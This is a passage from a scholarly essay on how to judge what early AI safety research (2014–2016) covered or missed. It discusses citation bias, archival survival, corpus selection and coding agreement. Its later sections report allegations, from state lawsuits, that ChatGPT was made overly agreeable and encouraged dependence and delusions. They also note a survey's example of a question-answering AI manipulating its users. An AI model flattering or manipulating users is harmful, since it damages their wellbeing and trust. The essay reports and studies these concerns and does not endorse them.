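*Corrigibility* was unlikely to be lost, because MIRI had also made it one of six papers supporting its first agenda. The 2013 model of developer races was fairly safe too, because it began as a technical report from the Institute but was later published in a journal. Working papers or slides that only the Institute held would be much easier to lose.

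The two rescues were valuable, but they favoured writers whom later researchers already cared about. LessWrong's team knew that Yudkowsky's pages on alignment mattered to its readers, but nobody rescues the blog of a student who wrote about AI in 2015 and then left the field. Suppose two groups each wrote 100 posts, and 90 survive from the first group and 50 from the second. The first group wrote half of the posts but accounts for 64% of those that survive (90/140). A subject that only the second group discussed will look rarer than it was.

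Moving a text also changes who reads it. Posts from the Agent Foundations Forum, which had a small technical audience, now appear beside later work on the same subjects. A reader who finds Taylor's posts on daemons there may assume that many people read them in 2017.

### Whether citations also measure usefulness

Many researchers would say that people cite a paper because it helps them. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were ready for experiments, so a student with a computer could start on one. Christiano and Brockman admitted that many of the problems were old, but pointed out that the paper explored them "in the context of cutting-edge systems", which is useful. An early lead can't explain why *Concrete Problems* became more prominent in later accounts than MIRI's first agenda, because it came out eighteen months after that agenda.

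The model can include usefulness. Suppose one paper is twice as useful as another, meaning that each of its citations counts double in attracting the next. If both start with the same number of citations, the more useful paper is ahead in about 97% of cases once they have 101 citations in total. But if the less useful paper already has ten citations when the more useful one appears with its first citation, the more useful one is ahead in only about 20% of cases at the same total. Citation counts are therefore a fair guide to usefulness only among texts that started together with similar publicity.

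The two agendas published about a month apart, in June and July 2016, are the closest thing to a fair comparison. They share four problems by MIRI's rough matching, and both owe something to Christiano. But two large organisations promoted one of them, and the other may soon have lost two of its authors, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the later gap was due to the papers themselves.

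How researchers use the papers they cite would be better evidence. A researcher who tests a method for limiting side effects on the kind of task that Amodei and colleagues proposed has used their paper, while one who names it in a sentence about the origins of the field, as Navaie does, may only be following custom. For each agenda, a historian could take a random sample of a hundred papers that cite it and count how many would have needed a different method or question without it.

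A historian could also look for reversals by collecting pairs of similar texts from the period, where one text had seven citations when the other had three. If existing citations were the only thing attracting new ones, the trailing text would eventually overtake the leader in about 9% of pairs. A much higher figure would mean that readers were finding better texts despite their slow start.

The rescue of Arbital offers another test, because it made old pages easier to find without improving their arguments. If citations to those pages rose faster after February 2025 than citations to comparable texts that had always been online, visibility probably explains some of the difference, though interest in the pages' subjects may have been growing anyway.

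### Building a list from evidence of the time

A historian can avoid most of these problems by ignoring everything written after the period. The evidence for such a list is any document that directed people to other texts at the time, such as a bibliography, a book review, a funder's recommendation or a call for grant proposals. Early January 2017 is a convenient closing date, because it allows the *Landscape* to count. Four rules keep the list honest:

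1. Count separate groups, not references. If three MIRI papers cite the same book, that is one group.
2. Leave out the authors' own organisations. Google's and OpenAI's posts about *Concrete Problems* don't count.
3. Allow for time. By the end of 2016 *Concrete Problems* had been out for six months and MIRI's first agenda for two years, so their first six months make a better comparison.
4. Combine all titles and versions of a text before counting, but quote only from a version that existed at the date in question.

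The table applies the first two rules and the closing date to some of the evidence from the period. A full search would add more names.

| Text | Outside groups that used, recommended or debated it |
|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | MIRI, Open Philanthropy, Brundage, Crawford and Calo (as critics) |
| Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper on safe agents | MIRI, Russell and colleagues, Amodei and colleagues |
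| MIRI's first agenda | Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy (with reservations) |
| *Concrete Problems* | Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |
| The Future of Life Institute's long survey | Open Philanthropy |
| MIRI's second agenda | Future of Life Institute |

*Superintelligence* comes first, as it would in most modern lists. Weld and Etzioni's paper comes second, although it is missing from Navaie's account of the field's origins. MIRI's first agenda ties with *Concrete Problems*, but the third rule would favour the newer paper, which gained both of its supporters within about six months.

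Counting groups undervalues the long survey. The Future of Life Institute referred applicants for its 2015 grants to the survey, but the second rule excludes this referral because the Institute was recommending its own work. Applicants still had a strong reason to read the survey closely, so a historian should note such cases beside the list.

Dates need checking even for these texts. The journal dates the article by Russell and colleagues to 31 December 2015, but some later bibliographies give 2016. A historian sorting texts by year could easily group it with *Concrete Problems*, although the Institute had circulated an earlier version in January 2015, a year and a half before that paper came out.

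## Published claims of omission tested against each kind of source

Critics have published several claims about what early AI safety missed, and most of them rest on only a few texts.

### What the critics read

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger studied what happens when several AI systems serve several parties. They wrote that much of the technical research people cited as relevant to catastrophic risk had concentrated on the simplest case, *single/single delegation*, in which one person or institution hands a task to one AI system. They thought this focus could mislead researchers because a powerful system would probably not remain the only one for long. Outsiders would want a share in controlling it, its makers could sell copies, and other groups would try to reproduce it.

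To support the claim, Critch and Krueger reviewed five agendas, including all four from 2014–2016. They found that MIRI's two agendas and *Concrete Problems* do not directly address systems with several stakeholders, but that Russell and colleagues' section on law and ethics "can be viewed as addressing multistakeholder delegation problems".

The claim is limited to technical research, and Critch and Krueger acknowledge a large amount of other thinking, much of it informal. They thank 18 people, including Bostrom, Soares, Christiano and Taylor, for conversations of at least three hours each. The limit matters because Bostrom gave a chapter to worlds with several AI powers. There was also an exception among technical projects. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute paid David Parkes to study how AI systems with many different owners could work together. This one grant would refute a claim that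 nobody had worked on the problem, but it does not refute a claim about what much of the research concentrated on.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, made a broader claim with less to support it. They compared three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* with real cases and concluded that "all too often the focus of AI safety is on the developer's control". One case was an Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in March 2018. Uber's managers could check afterwards what their test drivers had been doing but rarely did, and investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Another was an IBM system for advising on cancer treatment, which cost a Texas hospital $62 million. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and doctors never trusted it enough to use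 it on patients.

These cases are good evidence that accidents can have organisational causes. But three problems from one paper can't show what a whole field focused on, and the Uber crash happened after the period. In October 2016, Crawford and Calo also called for research on the whole social setting of AI systems, so the claim depends partly on whether they belong to the field. Raji and Dobbe's paper is listed under January 2024, but it cites nothing later than 2020, so they probably wrote it well before 2024.

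*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) offered a "revised and expanded collection of concrete problems" with "five years of hindsight". Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had co-written *Concrete Problems*. Its section on earlier work compared the list with five agendas, three of them from 2015 and 2016, but not with any books, forum posts or grants.

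Hendrycks and colleagues added the risk that large models will develop abilities nobody expected. They attribute this problem to recent progress, so they are not accusing anyone of having missed it in 2016. They also added cyberattacks, including attacks on the ordinary software around an AI system. Steinhardt had raised a question about computer security with Open Philanthropy in 2015, so the subject was less new to him than a comparison of agendas suggests.

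Retrospectives from 2025 and 2026 use more kinds of evidence, but some of it is impossible to check. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that alignment researchers were unwilling to challenge powerful people and companies. He names four posts that discussed the issue before ChatGPT and says there were very few others. One of the four is Scott Alexander's objection to OpenAI, almost certainly the blog post that Hassabis sent to Musk in January 2016. Ngo also draws on forum comments, two books by journalists, a long document that Dario Amodei never released, and his own memory. When he reread one of the four posts, he found that he had downvoted it, and he thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI.

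Ngo's claim is about attention, so Alexander's post doesn't refute it. But Ngo doesn't count the posts, so readers have to trust his judgement of what "very few" means.

The comments under the first post in his series, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, show how hard such disputes are to settle from memory. Wei Dai wrote that in 2016 MIRI was still planning to build a self-improving AI itself. Ngo asked for a source. Dai cited a plan from about 2013, the lack of any clear retraction until much later, and a private remark by someone who had worked at MIRI. The second point is an argument from silence, which is strong only if MIRI would probably have announced a change of plan.

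*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, quotes his list of the community's mistakes, so the two posts count as only one source for that list.

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist who now works for the funder once called Open Philanthropy, reached a much kinder verdict in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). He says there that he was wrong to write, after attending EA Global in 2015, that the movement's interest in AI risk distracted from helping the world's poorest people. His evidence comes largely from that one conference and the people he remembers meeting there, such as Chris Olah and Amanda Askell, who both became prominent at Anthropic. He admits that he does not remember everyone, and people who became famous are easier to remember. He was also judging whether the community was right that AI would matter, and a community can be right about that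 and still miss a particular danger.

Some academic accounts rely on other people's summaries. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes Ahmed and colleagues' claim that the safety community had settled on "a narrow set of technical solutions". Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and *Concrete Problems*, and describe alignment as one of the approaches that emerged from that paper. But MIRI had used "Aligning" in the title of its first agenda eighteen months before *Concrete Problems* appeared.

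### Harm to ordinary users of conversational AI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged people to trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other age-appropriate protections.

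*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) connects the suits with an $18 billion settlement that Meta had agreed to over children's safety. The states were extending their scrutiny from social media to AI, but they also raised older AI safety concerns. Some want the courts to restrict self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that it is aligned with human values, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) mentions hacking in its headline.

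Nobody knows how common these harms are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI finding that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With the 900 million weekly users reported in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), that would be about 1.35 million people. That study examined 185 reports from people who believed that a chatbot had contributed to mental harm. Because these people had chosen to come forward, the study did not try to estimate how common such harm is or determine whether chatbots caused it.

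Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, argue that safety research has concentrated on harms such as misinformation, bias and unreliable systems, and has left emotional harm "fragmented and undertheorised". They point out that emotional harm often builds up over weeks or months, so an evaluator who checks one reply at a time may miss it. The safety research they cite for this gap dates from 2021 to 2025, so a critic making the same claim about 2014–2016 needs evidence from those years.

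The clearest evidence from the period is in *Concrete Problems*, which remarks that speech systems typically have less potential to cause harm than industrial machinery and gives the example of a language model that produces offensive text. These passages put harm to users at the "mentioned" level. A reader could rate it "argued" instead, because that level includes reasons for not taking a problem seriously, but a single comparison is a weak argument.

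Other texts come close to describing the problem. The Future of Life Institute's survey describes a question-answering system that might manipulate its users to gain knowledge, whereas the states accuse OpenAI of designing a chatbot to win people's trust. Bostrom discussed machines that only answer questions, but mainly as a way of keeping humanity safe from a superintelligence. Neither passage describes a chatbot that makes a person dependent on it or encourages a person's delusions.

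Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the obvious test case from the period. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. *Concrete Problems* appeared three months later, and Amodei and colleagues may have had Tay in mind when they chose their example of offensive text.

How other AI safety researchers reacted to Tay is an open question. To answer it, a historian would have to search forum posts, blogs, newsletters and social media from the spring of 2016, preferably in copies saved at the time. The search should also cover talks, letters and grant summaries, and include discussions of chatbots in general. Without that search, there isn't enough evidence to conclude that these sources omitted Tay.

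Even a long discussion of Tay might not count. People could have treated it as misuse, because users provoked the chatbot, or as a premature product release. A historian would need to find somebody asking what such systems might do to the people who talk to them.

Researchers in neighbouring fields may have come closer. Ifländer and colleagues date the spread of systems that respond to human emotion to the 1990s. When Raji and Dobbe mention screen addiction, they cite a 2014 article about teenagers and binge watching. Such work raises the same difficulty as fairness research, because it would count if sources were chosen by topic but not if they were chosen by community.

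In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Hendrycks and colleagues asked how we should act "if many humans spend most of their time chatting with compelling bots". They also wrote that platforms that maximised clicks had unintentionally addicted many users. So two of the people who wrote *Concrete Problems* had at least considered the subject by then, but this isn't evidence of what they thought in 2016.

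### Six problems by kind of source

The table gives the highest level each problem is known to have reached in each kind of source by the end of 2016. "Open" means there is not yet enough evidence for a score. "Outside" means the problem is outside the subject of the fairness texts, so its absence from them is uninformative.

| Problem | Four agendas | *Superintelligence* | Posts, blogs and wikis | Talks and letters | Grants and funders' write-ups | Fairness research |
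|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned goals | absent | open | argued | open | worked on (drift only) | outside |
| Rivalry and concentration of power | mentioned | worked on | argued | argued | prioritised (under a wider heading) | outside |
| Misuse | mentioned | open | argued | argued | argued | outside |
| Discrimination | mentioned | open | open | mentioned | open | worked on |
| Moral status of digital minds | mentioned | argued | argued | open | mentioned | outside |
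| Harm to users of conversational AI | mentioned | open | open | open | open | open |

Some of these scores are debatable. Seth Herd's grant was for research on whether a system's original motivations would drift, which is only part of the problem of learned goals. Bostrom's policy centre was meant to cover much more than rivalry. In the posts column, the scores for rivalry and misuse both rest on the blog post that Hassabis sent to Musk, which argued that openness could help an unscrupulous developer.

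The book's score for rivalry comes from the 2013 model of developer races. Critch and Krueger date this model to 2016, when a journal published it, so a reader relying on their reference list would date the research three years too late.

### What changes the verdict

The number of omissions depends on the corpus and the required level. The next table shows how many of the six problems fall below each level in three corpora. Open cells count as silent, so further searches could lower the figures for the two wider corpora but not raise them.

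| Required level | Four agendas | All AI safety sources | AI safety sources and fairness research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Argued | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Prioritised | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Worked on | 6 | 4 | 3 |

A critic who reads only the agendas and requires an argument finds that all six problems were omitted. A defender who also requires an argument but adds the other AI safety sources finds two omissions, discrimination and harm to users. A defender who reads only the agendas but accepts a mention finds one, learned goals. Adding sources and accepting a mention therefore reduce the total by similar amounts but leave different omissions.

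Whether learned goals were omitted depends only on the choice of sources, because the agendas contain nothing on the subject. Rivalry, misuse and the moral status of digital minds no longer count as omissions if the defender either adds sources or lowers the level of treatment required. Discrimination reaches the "argued" level only if the corpus includes fairness research, so the disagreement there is about whether fairness researchers belonged to the field.

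Some verdicts are more stable. None of the six problems was a topic in any of the four agendas, so a critic can safely say that they were not priorities in those agendas. The AI safety sources scored here also show no one prioritising or researching the moral status of digital minds. The same is true of misuse, unless the Future of Life Institute's one grant on autonomous weapons counts. The verdict on digital minds might still change in a corpus that included philosophy, since Sotala and Yampolskiy cited six works on the moral rights of machines.

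The count also depends on how similar two problems must be for research on one to count as research on the other. If research on motivational drift does not count as research on learned goals, the number of omissions at the two highest levels rises from four to five in the AI safety sources, and from three to four when fairness research is included.

On harm to users, a critic can already say that Amodei and colleagues underrated the danger of systems that only talk to people. It is too early to say the whole field overlooked it, because five of the six cells are open.

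### A procedure for choosing a corpus

A historian or critic can avoid most of these difficulties by making the main decisions before reading.

1. *State the size of the claim.* "Amodei and colleagues underrated chatbots" is a claim about one paper. "AI safety ignored the users of chatbots" is a claim about a field, and the critic must say who belonged to it and whether "ignored" means that nobody mentioned them or that nobody did research on them.
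2. *Match the corpus to the claim.* For the claim about the paper, the paper is enough. For what its authors had considered, a historian also needs their posts, interviews and letters. The reference list is a good place to start, since Amodei and colleagues cite a post from June 2015 on Steinhardt's blog about long-term and short-term safety challenges. A claim about the field needs every kind of source in the table, in versions that existed at the time.
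3. *Fix the list of problems and the required level before reading.* The list should include dangers that never materialised, so that hindsight does not choose all the tests. Each problem also needs a definition.
4. *Have two people code the texts separately.* They should give each text a level for each problem without seeing the other's scores, then publish how often they agreed and how they settled their differences.
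5. *Report the verdict under at least two corpora.* One should be the narrowest that fits the claim, and the other should include the sources a reasonable opponent would add. If the verdicts differ, readers need to know which sources made the difference.

The definitions matter because people can classify the same event differently. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, discusses cases in which chatbots apparently induced psychosis. It treats them mainly as evidence that developers cannot control what their systems do, even when they try hard to stop this behaviour. One coder might file the page under harm to users and another under learned goals. The historian could count a text towards both problems, but should decide this in advance.

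Simple percentages can exaggerate how well two coders agree, especially about rare problems. Suppose each coder finds harm to users in four out of 100 posts, but only two of these are the same posts. They agree on those two and on the 94 posts where neither found anything, which makes 96%. But two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

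kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, and kappa is only 0.48, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The coders should discuss the four disputed posts before anyone relies on their counts.

Critics may object that a defender can excuse any field by adding more sources, since somebody in several thousand posts will have mentioned almost every danger. They are right about mentions, because none of the six problems is an omission at the "mentioned" level when all the AI safety sources are included.

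Fixing the level in advance prevents this. If the claim is that the field did not prioritise a problem, passing remarks do not refute it, however many there are. A defender has to find somebody who gave the problem money, time or space. Four of the six problems still fail that test in the AI safety sources. A critic might reply that a single small project is enough to reach "worked on", in which case the historian should also report attention share. Herd's $98,400, for example, was about 1.5% of the money in the Future of Life Institute's list of 37 grants.

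A wide corpus can also help the critic, because the absence of a concern is stronger evidence in a corpus where it would probably have left a trace. If a careful search of the period's posts, talks, letters and grants found nothing on harm to chatbot users beyond the two passages in *Concrete Problems*, the critic would have a much stronger case for a blind spot than the four agendas could provide.
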